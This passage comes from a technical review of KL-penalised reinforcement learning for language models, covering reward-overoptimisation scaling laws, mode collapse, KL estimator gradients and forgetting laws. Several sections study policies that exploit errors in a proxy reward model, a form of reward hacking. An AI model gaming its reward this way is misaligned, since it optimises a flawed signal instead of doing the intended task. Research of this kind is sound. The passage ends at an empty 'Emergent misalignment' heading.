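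Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that preference pairs leave the training problem underdetermined. The loss depends only on how the policy treats the two responses in each pair, so many policies fit the data equally well, including some that favour poor responses that aren't in the data. A trained model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was also a poor predictor of the quality of its summaries, and among models of the same size the two were essentially unrelated.

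Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. These data support a rise and fall on a square-root scale, but they can't show which formula is right.

### How far can the preference data take a policy?

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data made a proxy safe to optimise for longer, as expected, but the pattern was too irregular for a formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

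Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law that includes the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their model has a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent Gaussian gold reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable as answers. The policy sees M comparisons between pairs of responses and then picks an answer. Its gain can't exceed

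σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

The limit from K is again the square-root law. The limit from M comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the comparisons provide no information about other responses. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, and the expected maximum grows as the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

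A policy can come close to this limit by using about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. This takes M comparisons and gives a complete ranking, from which the policy picks the best suitable answer. Since the logarithm of √M is half of log M, this gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2 when K and M are large. The growth rate is the same when the labels are noisy, as human choices are.

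With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 4.2σ, and raising the KL budget K above 8.7 nats doesn't increase it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 4.7σ and the useful budget to 11.0 nats. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing K with log(pM), which means adding 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Developers can't get a starting value for K from this advice, because p is an idealised quantity that they can't measure from a dataset.

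They tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 user prompts, and the proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also reweighted the same responses by the exponential tilt.

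A straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold reward (R²) when labels had no noise and 95–96% when they did. A line in √M explained 72–80%, so the gain clearly grows much more slowly than √M. The evidence for √(log M) as the exact form is weaker, because a line in log M fitted almost as well in most settings and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and over so short a range it is nearly linear in log M.

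The experiment tests only part of the law. Aouad and colleagues picked the best n for each proxy using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have, and they didn't train any policy with reinforcement learning. They increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more labels from the benefit of more varied prompts. Their theory predicts that the gain levels off once K passes the data limit, but it doesn't predict the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because it assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons.

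The choice of responses to label also matters. When Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected a proxy with labels on base-model samples, the trained policy still exploited the proxy's errors. Labelling responses chosen using a policy already optimised against the proxy reduced the problem. Gao and colleagues considered collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy and retraining the proxy k times during training. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up, their formula predicts an extra gold reward of b × d × log k, but they did not test this.

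### Why KL can't compare methods

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach a given gold reward and to overoptimise. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning, and with the logarithm of n in best-of-n. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

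The earlier split of the KL by a single event also works for levels of reward, and it shows how this can happen:

KL(π‖π0) = KL between the two distributions of reward + average KL among responses with equal reward

Best-of-n selects only on reward, so the second part is zero if ties are broken at random. It is also zero for the exact tilt. A trained network can change its phrasing, formatting or choice of topic in ways that don't affect the reward, and these changes add to the second part. Suppose a trained policy has the same distribution of rewards as best-of-16, which has a KL of 1.8 nats, but its style has also drifted by 0.02 nats per token. Over 400 tokens the drift adds 8 nats. The total of 9.8 nats is almost the KL of best-of-60,000, although the policy's rewards are no higher than those of best-of-16.

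Policies with equal KL can also carry very different risks. Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely, because the response has to turn up among the n draws. If the proxy overrates a one-in-a-million response, best-of-n with n = 1,000 would give it at most one time in a thousand, while a trained policy at the same 5.9 nats could give it almost half the time.

The KL in the opposite direction, KL(π0‖π), also differs. For best-of-1,000 it is up to 992 nats, because a response in the lower half of the reference's output almost never beats 999 others. For a tilt with Gaussian rewards and the same KL(π‖π0), it is 5.9 nats. The two policies have nearly the same average reward, but the tilt still produces some weak responses that best-of-n almost never produces.

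## Does training reach the distribution the formula predicts?

The exponential tilt π* maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, but a training run may not reach it. A policy π has a penalized reward β × KL(π‖π*) below the maximum, an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also derives. At β = 0.001, a policy 10 nats from π* is only 0.01 below the maximum, so a run can score almost as high as possible and still end far from π*.

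Pass-or-fail rewards make it simple to test whether training reaches π*, because π* keeps the reference model's proportions among correct responses. If the reference produces nine correct bare answers for each correct fully worked one, the trained model should too.

### How narrow is the optimum?

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses less varied, an effect that researchers call mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimal distribution is itself often narrow, so even training that reached it exactly would reduce variety.

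If two responses are equally likely under the reference, π* makes the one with the higher reward exp(reward gap/β) times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 gives a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Because a reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, one kind of response can end up with nearly all the probability.

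Equal rewards cause a different problem, because π* keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers. Suppose both correct answers in the earlier mathematics example earn a reward of 1 and the wrong answer earns 0. At β = 0.25, π* gives the bare answer 77% of the time and full working 9%. Lowering β toward zero removes the remaining wrong answers but leaves the ratio of bare answers to full working at nine to one.

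"Collapse" is a strong word for this second case, because π* is exactly as varied as the reference among correct responses. If the reference solves a problem in many ways, π* does too.

GX-Chen and colleagues also argue that a flexible model that minimises KL to a target distribution matches all of the target's peaks, whichever direction of KL it minimises. This disputes a common explanation of mode collapse. Lambert describes minimising KL from the policy to a target as "mode seeking", because the policy can settle on one of the target's peaks with little penalty for ignoring the others. GX-Chen and colleagues say this happens when the model is too simple to fit the target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Changing the penalty to KL(π0‖π) changes the optimum, but the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses stays the same as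 in the reference model.

In a small simulation, training behaved as the formula predicts. The policy chose among 100 options. One group of options earned a reward of 0.75, and another group, rarer under the reference, earned 1. The formula predicts that the policy's preference switches between the two groups at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. These runs took 3,000 steps with 32 samples each, or 96,000 draws from only 100 options.

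### A nonzero probability can still be negligible

A proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) seems to rule out mode collapse. The paper trains one model to write plausible mistakes and another to detect them in each step of a solution. It shows that the KL-penalised optimum π* gives a response positive probability whenever the reference π0 does, because π* is π0 times an exponential, which is never zero. Juneja, Nathani and Wang conclude that the model writing the mistakes can't collapse to one response or a small set of responses.

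The proof is correct, but it doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who ask how much probability each good response gets. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1, the weaker response is still in the support of π*, but its probability is about one in 10⁴³, so no one will ever sample it. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest rewards as the KL coefficient approaches zero.

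Their training objective also includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this combination. With a bonus of weight η, it is proportional to

π0(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(y)/(β+η))

The power on π0 flattens the reference, so a bonus brings the probabilities of equally rewarded responses closer together. If η equals β, a nine-to-one ratio between two such responses falls to three to one. The bonus also flattens the reference among wrong answers, including rare ones.

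### Why can training collapse further than the optimum?

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, the more likely answer under the base model.

The revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says that the objective induces collapse whatever algorithm optimises it, but this experiment suggests that the algorithm also matters. Because both answers earn the same reward, π* keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s in every run. Total collapse therefore fits the formula only if the base model already gave one answer almost every time. The description also implies that some runs settled on 2, and if so, no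 single ratio can account for all the runs.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism for this further loss. They analyse a policy that keeps one adjustable score for each outcome and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as a language model does for tokens. The policy follows the exact gradient of its average reward, with no KL penalty. For outcomes a and b,

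rate of change of log[π(a)/π(b)] = π(a) × A(a) − π(b) × A(b)

Here A, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Two correct answers with equal rewards have equal advantages, but each advantage is multiplied by the answer's probability, so the more common answer gets a larger push and becomes even more common.

In the mathematics example, the bare answer starts nine times as common as full working, and both earn a reward of 1. At π* the ratio would still be nine to one. Solving the equation instead gives a ratio of about 25 to one when the policy is right half the time, and about 240 to one when it is right 99% of the time.

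When correct answers earn equal rewards, collapse depends on the optimisation algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues say it doesn't and blame the expected-reward objective. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly has the same expected reward, so a ratio of 240 to one between two correct answers scores no higher than nine to one. The extra factor of π(a) comes from following the gradient with respect to softmax scores. An update that changed each log-probability in proportion to its advantage would preserve the original ratio. The paper's abstract describes this kind of rule, with drift that depends only on the difference in rewards, but its theorem does not.

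A KL penalty opposes the drift. It effectively lowers each response's reward by β log[π(y)/π0(y)], so a response that has grown too common gets a slightly lower reward. At β = 0.001, however, shifting the odds from 9:1 to 240:1 creates a difference of only 0.003 in effective reward. Sampling noise could easily hide a difference this small, which may be why the 1-or-2 runs collapsed.

Sinha and colleagues show the same drift on a grid where two endpoints earn equal rewards, with 35 paths leading to one and 7 to the other. If every path were equally likely, the policy would reach the first endpoint 83% of the time. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both endpoints early in training, but by the end it went to the first almost every time.

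### Changing the reward to keep variety

GX-Chen and colleagues restore variety by giving rarer good responses a higher reward. They pick a good response z that is common under the reference, and give every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β log[π0(z)/π0(y)]

The bonus exactly cancels the reference's preference, so all good responses are equally likely at the new optimum. In the mathematics example at β = 0.25, full working needs a bonus of 0.55. Each kind of correct answer then has a probability of 46% at the optimum. On the 1-or-2 task, many runs with this change gave both numbers about equally often.

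The gains were less clear for Qwen3-1.7B trained on open-ended creative prompts. The average number of distinct answers rose from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.14, an increase of less than one standard error, and a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell slightly. A version with KL(π0‖π) as the penalty raised the average number of distinct answers to 4.62.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current group of samples. Without a KL penalty, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known set of valid answers, but kept a KL penalty in all the runs. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model produced.

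| Task | GRPO | With frequency scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

Frequency scaling requires deciding which responses count as the same outcome. If outcomes are defined by the final answer, all correct responses to a mathematics problem with one answer count as the same outcome, so the method does nothing to preserve different ways of solving it.

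### Can a correct KL estimate give the wrong gradient?

Training software usually estimates the KL with either K1, the simple log ratio, or K3, Schulman's estimator, which adds π0/π − 1 to K1. Both are right on average, but *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that training with them can still move the policy in the wrong direction.

This happens because changing the weights affects the KL in two ways: it changes the estimate for each response and how often the policy writes that response. Software that puts the penalty in the reward subtracts the estimate from the score as a fixed number, so it captures only the change in frequency. If the penalty is in the loss instead, the software differentiates the estimate but ignores the change in frequency.

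For K1, the change in the estimates averages to zero, because a policy that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely. Using K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while using it in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average. K3 gives the correct gradient only when it is used in both the reward and the loss.

| Estimator and placement | Quantity that the average update reduces | Result in training |
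|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | KL(π‖π0) | Stable |
| K1 in loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 in reward | KL(π‖π0) minus KL(π0‖π) at each token | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in loss | KL(π0‖π) at each token | Stable |

Putting K3 in the reward can turn the penalty into a bonus. Suppose the reference gives two tokens 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%. KL(π‖π0) is 0.37 nats and KL(π0‖π) is 0.51, so the quantity in the table, the first minus the second, is −0.14. At 99% and 1% it is −0.98. The update therefore rewards the policy for becoming more certain than the reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* suggests that high bias and variance caused the collapses, and this bias would encourage them.

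K3 in the loss is the form that GRPO made popular, and it penalises KL in the opposite direction from the one in the derivation of π*. GX-Chen and colleagues give the optimum for a KL(π0‖π) penalty:

π(y) = β × π0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is the constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, this optimum gives the wrong answer 44.5% of the time, the bare answer 8.8% and full working 46.7%. The exponential tilt gives 74%, 20% and 6% for the same three responses. GRPO applies its penalty at each token, so this formula is exact only when a single token decides between the responses. Still, a GRPO model that differs from π* may be close to the optimum for the penalty it was trained with.

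The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four values of β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every value in both models. K1 in the loss was unstable at some values for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward produced better models.

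At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher with K1 than with K3 on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms. Llama scored 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on science. A correct gradient may not fully explain these gains. Performance improved in both settings as β fell, and K3 in the loss kept KL(π0‖π) lower, so some of K1's advantage may come from a penalty that was weaker in practice. Comparing the models at the same distance from the reference would separate the two explanations.

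*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also found that K1 worked better than K3 when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its method adjusts the credit for each token using the KL of the tokens that follow. K3 is never negative, so its running total always shifts the credit in the same direction. K1 can be positive or negative, which lets the method distinguish helpful departures from harmful ones. Penalising KL(π‖π0) worked better than penalising KL(π0‖π). The paper attributes this to the KL(π0‖π) penalty keeping the policy too uncertain for mathematics.

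### Responses that training never samples

Even a perfect estimator can't reward a response that the policy never generates. Suppose the only correct answer to a problem has a probability of one in a million. If the policy generates 16 answers on each of 1,000 visits to the problem, the chance that at least one of the 16,000 is correct is 1.6%.

The formula for the optimum does not account for this. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, π* gives the correct answer 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. Lowering β does not change the chance of finding the answer at the start of training, so the gap between the formula and a real run can be widest at small β, where the predicted change is largest.

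Most runs make far fewer than 16,000 attempts at each problem. *A Comedy of Estimators* sampled five responses per prompt in its main mathematics runs, with a batch size of 256 and 7,500 training problems. If the batch size counts prompts, 250 steps give about 43 attempts per problem. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would have a 4% chance of appearing at least once in those attempts.

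Under GRPO, the reward produces no update if every response in a group earns 0, because no response is above the group's average. A KL penalty can still change the policy, but it pulls it towards the reference model, where the correct answer is just as rare.

These figures assume that the answer's probability stays fixed until the policy samples it. But the policy uses the same weights for every problem, so success on easier problems can make the rare answer more likely. The obstacle is most serious for responses unlike any the policy already earns rewards for. The methods that GX-Chen and Sinha and their colleagues propose for raising the rewards of rare responses don't remove it, because they can adjust only the rewards of responses in the current samples.

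### What happens without a penalty?

Many recent RLVR recipes leave out the KL penalty. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, the argument for omitting it in DAPO is that this lets the model explore further and saves memory. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers is optimal, so training has no single π* to reach.

The end point depends instead on the number of steps and other training settings. In the softmax example, the longer training runs, the more the common correct answer outnumbers the rarer one. The Qwen team's comparison of DAPO runs showed that limits on single updates also matter. With a lower learning rate, the model moves less in the same number of steps. Even without the penalty, training on the model's own samples tends to favour solutions near the starting point.

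The Qwen team's DAPO model outperformed its SimpleRL model, but the two recipes differ in more than the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* offers a cleaner comparison because it used the same algorithm throughout. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, and the run without a penalty did best. The penalised runs all used β = 0.1, so a weaker penalty might have done as well.

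The result changed when the samples were out of date. In asynchronous training, some processors keep writing responses with an older copy of the policy while others update the current one. This saves time, but the policy learns from responses it might no longer write. The paper's experiments trained the same model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at three levels of delay. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with one at β = 0.005, whether the penalty was K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on competition mathematics. None of the four settings gives an exact gradient when the samples are out of date, so the penalty kept training stable here but did not make it follow the exact gradient toward π*.

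*ARMOR* (2026) reports that a KL(π‖π0) penalty isn't always enough for stable progress, even when the reference is the best policy found so far. A penalty strong enough to hold the policy in place suppressed useful exploration as well as harmful drift. *ARMOR* attributes this to KL(π‖π0) being mode-seeking, the explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues dispute. A simpler reason, which applies to either direction of KL, is that the penalty measures how far a response's probability has moved, so a new correct solution can increase the penalty as much as a new mistake.

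## Does the shift on the training task predict what changes elsewhere?

The exponential tilt applies to each prompt separately, reweighting the responses to that prompt by their rewards. If a prompt never appears in training, its responses receive no reward, so the tilt leaves the reference distribution unchanged. Real models do change on such prompts, because they use the same parameters for every prompt.

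The earlier formula for small updates allows a small shift on the training task to come with a large one elsewhere, because the KL depends on the Fisher information, which differs between sets of prompts. If a weight has a Fisher information of 1 on the training prompts and 100 on some others, moving it by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.005 nats on the training prompts and 0.5 nats on the others. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

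### A law of forgetting

Most of these experiments concern forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, varying settings such as learning rate. The GRPO runs rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. The SFT examples came from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The team then tested every model on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

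As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed. The SFT models' benchmark scores fell as the models improved, most severely in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with sharp losses.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π0‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and the researchers attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. A developer could use such a function to predict forgetting without any data from the old tasks.

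A wide search on language models would have taken too much compute, so the team compared possible predictors of forgetting on a small image-classifying network. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits by parity, with any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The team then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL(π0‖π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. KL(π‖π0) did nearly as well, at 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%. Sparse weight updates didn't explain forgetting, since the sparsity disappeared when the team trained in 32-bit precision, with no change in performance.

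KL(π0‖π) also depends heavily on how far training reduces the probability of the reference's mistakes. If the reference is wrong 90% of the time and training cuts this to 1%, KL(π0‖π) is at least 3.8 nats. Cutting it to 0.01% raises that minimum to 8.0 nats, while the minimum for KL(π‖π0) rises only from 2.2 to 2.3. Two models with almost the same accuracy can therefore be at very different distances from the reference when measured by KL(π0‖π), as the law does.

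### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Many policies solve the digit task perfectly, because an image of a 4 can be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which distribution over correct labels was closest to the original network's, then ran SFT on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused roughly as much forgetting as that network had shown. In this task, then, forgetting depended much more on the distribution the network learned than on the algorithm. The team didn't run the oracle test on language models.

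The paper defines the oracle as the always-correct distribution q with the smallest KL(π0‖q), but if π0 ever makes a mistake, this KL is infinite for every such q. The definition works with KL(q‖π0) instead, and the oracle is then the filtered distribution from the discussion of SFT.

The theoretical argument for reinforcement learning uses the same filter. At each step the policy samples answers, and a pass-or-fail reward picks out the correct ones. These correct samples follow the always-correct distribution closest to the current policy, and the update moves the policy towards it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this leads to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0) among the always-correct policies that the network can represent. SFT instead moves the policy towards its demonstrations, however far they are from the reference. In the earlier mathematics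 example, the closest always-correct policy is 2.3 nats from the reference, while demonstrations that always show full working lead to a policy 4.6 nats away.

The proof assumes that the policies form an exponential family, which neural networks generally don't. It also assumes that each update fits the filtered distribution almost as well as the network can, whereas real training takes a small step and samples again. Small steps favour the more common correct answer. In the softmax calculation, that answer ended up about 240 times as likely as the rarer one when the policy was right 99% of the time. This added only 0.09 nats to the minimum of 2.2, so the policy still ended near the closest solution.

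The theorem also concerns KL(π‖π0), while the law of forgetting uses KL(π0‖π). At a fixed success rate, both are smallest when the policy keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones, so the argument roughly applies to KL(π0‖π) too. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) splits KL(π0‖π) into a part that depends on the success rate and a part that depends on these proportions, to argue that a teacher with different proportions causes extra forgetting. The paper assumes the law of forgetting, so its result isn't further evidence for the law.

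### A weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the number puzzle Countdown. In one extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a test of conversation before training, and none after SFT on Countdown. When trained on Countdown with GRPO instead, it won 42.0%.

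The team measured KL(π0‖π) for its two smallest models. In the table, "Self-SFT" means SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, while ordinary SFT used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the KL, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
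| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest loss in every row. Overall, though, the correlation between KL and loss was only 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation in loss. Of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL had the smaller loss in four of the six rows. The relationship was also irregular across tasks. Llama lost nothing at a KL of 70.6 with GRPO on Countdown, but 34.6 points at a KL of 39.3 with Self-SFT on general knowledge.

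Some of this irregularity may come from the measurement. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples, and values near 1,000 are presumably totals over whole responses. The results still show that KL on one task doesn't measure how much the model forgets on another.

Self-SFT is close to a language-model version of the oracle test, because its ideal target is the filtered distribution. Yet it caused far more forgetting than GRPO. The model trained on at most five answers per prompt and made two passes over them, so it may have learned those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass largely fixed the problem. Qwen models trained this way roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting.

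Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a simulation that represents old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves. When the policy was a single bell curve, RL-style training forgot slightly more than SFT-style training. When the policy had two curves, RL-style training moved one to the new task and left the other largely in place, while SFT-style training took probability from the old curve. RL-style training also began to forget when the new task was far from both of the policy's curves. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves a related result, that the pressure on the old curve is exponentially small when the old and new curves are well separated.

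Both models place the old and new behaviour in a single distribution, as if they were two kinds of answer to one prompt. Neither accounts for how training on one prompt changes the answers to another through shared weights, so the cross-prompt link in the law of forgetting remains unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism for it.

### What protects old abilities?

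Shenfeld's and Chen's groups both credit on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current model. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, on seven sets of visual questions in sequence. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. The learning rate for SFT was ten times as high, which may account for part of the difference.

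*RL's Razor* describes Lai and colleagues' explanation as learning from negative examples, the wrong answers that reinforcement learning makes less likely. To test that idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions in four ways:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own samples | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed data from other sources | SFT | SimPO |

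The two methods in the top row forgot less and reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence. Adding wrong answers to fixed data gave results like those of SFT, so negative examples don't explain why the two methods forgot less.

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues instead credit selective updates, since GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. SFT pushes the model towards the given answer even if the model already knows it or is far from being able to produce it. Chen and colleagues replied to an earlier version by training with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. Training with it on knowledge or Countdown caused no loss. After training on instruction following, Llama 8B lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE, 3.4 with GRPO and 27.8 with SFT.

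These replies test only half of the selective-update explanation. REINFORCE and 1–0 Reinforce learn from problems the model always solves, but a reward of zero still gives them no update on problems it always fails. Self-SFT also skips the problems the model always fails, yet it forgets heavily, so skipping them can't be enough to prevent forgetting. Lai and colleagues' filtering experiment also fits their explanation poorly. If GRPO already ignores problems the model can't solve, removing them before training should change little, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

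The KL penalty isn't the main protection either. Chen and colleagues found similar gains and losses without it, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that removing it changed little for either algorithm tested. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, removing the penalty lowered the final average accuracy only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but some runs became unstable and had to be restarted. The average on the training tasks also didn't reveal a much larger drop on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. When the model reasoned step by step, it scored 88.5% on POPE with the penalty and 74.2% without it.

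Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, question whether on-policy data is needed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use and compared two SFT runs. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.0 point lower on tool use but 9.3 points higher on old abilities. They also repeated Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama 8B trained on general knowledge, and found SFT settings that matched GRPO's accuracy with essentially no forgetting.

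On-policy training still had an advantage on a harder task. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see the demonstration guides the model's own answers. They used the settings that gave each method its best combined score. On bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The two methods were about equal on chemistry and tool use. Neither the size of the weight change nor the training loss predicted severe forgetting. The paper doesn't test KL, so the gentler SFT runs may have forgotten less because they stayed closer to the starting model, as the law predicts.

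Two other papers look for the cause of forgetting in the SFT data. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes it to tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, which are common in SFT data and rare in a model's own samples. Masking these tokens during training nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks. This is compatible with the KL account, because learning to produce a very unlikely token requires a large KL divergence at that position. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that forgetting depends on the match between the model that wrote the SFT answers and the model trained on them. The answers came from a Qwen model, and a Gemma model trained on them forgot much more broadly than a Qwen model did.

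### Does the law hold in later tests?

*TMS* (2026), which proposes a variant of SFT, supports the law: methods that moved the model further from the base model on new-task prompts tended to cause more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) had mixed results with Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. KL per token had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each correlation used only six points, which is too few to establish or refute a law.

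How well KL predicts changes elsewhere may also depend on whether it is measured per token or per response. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and compared KL with the change in accuracy on old tasks. Models with a larger KL tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.19 for KL per token and −0.48 for KL per response. Dividing by length may hide part of the shift, but even KL per response was only a moderate predictor.

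Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case that is harder to reconcile with the KL account. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. The final model retained more old abilities than the SFT model, although its KL(π0‖π) was larger. They measured this KL on prompts from the old tasks, so the result doesn't directly test a law about KL on the new task. But if KL gives the wrong ranking of two models even on the prompts where forgetting occurs, it is unlikely to be more reliable when measured on other prompts.

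Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that the model's internal mechanisms matter more than its output probabilities. They identified the attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, that the original model used for chemistry questions. The model still used about 68% of these heads after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT alone. Because these heads were used for the new task, their link to old abilities is indirect. A simpler possibility is that reinforcement learning changed the wording of answers in ways that raised the KL without making them wrong.

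### Emergent misalignment

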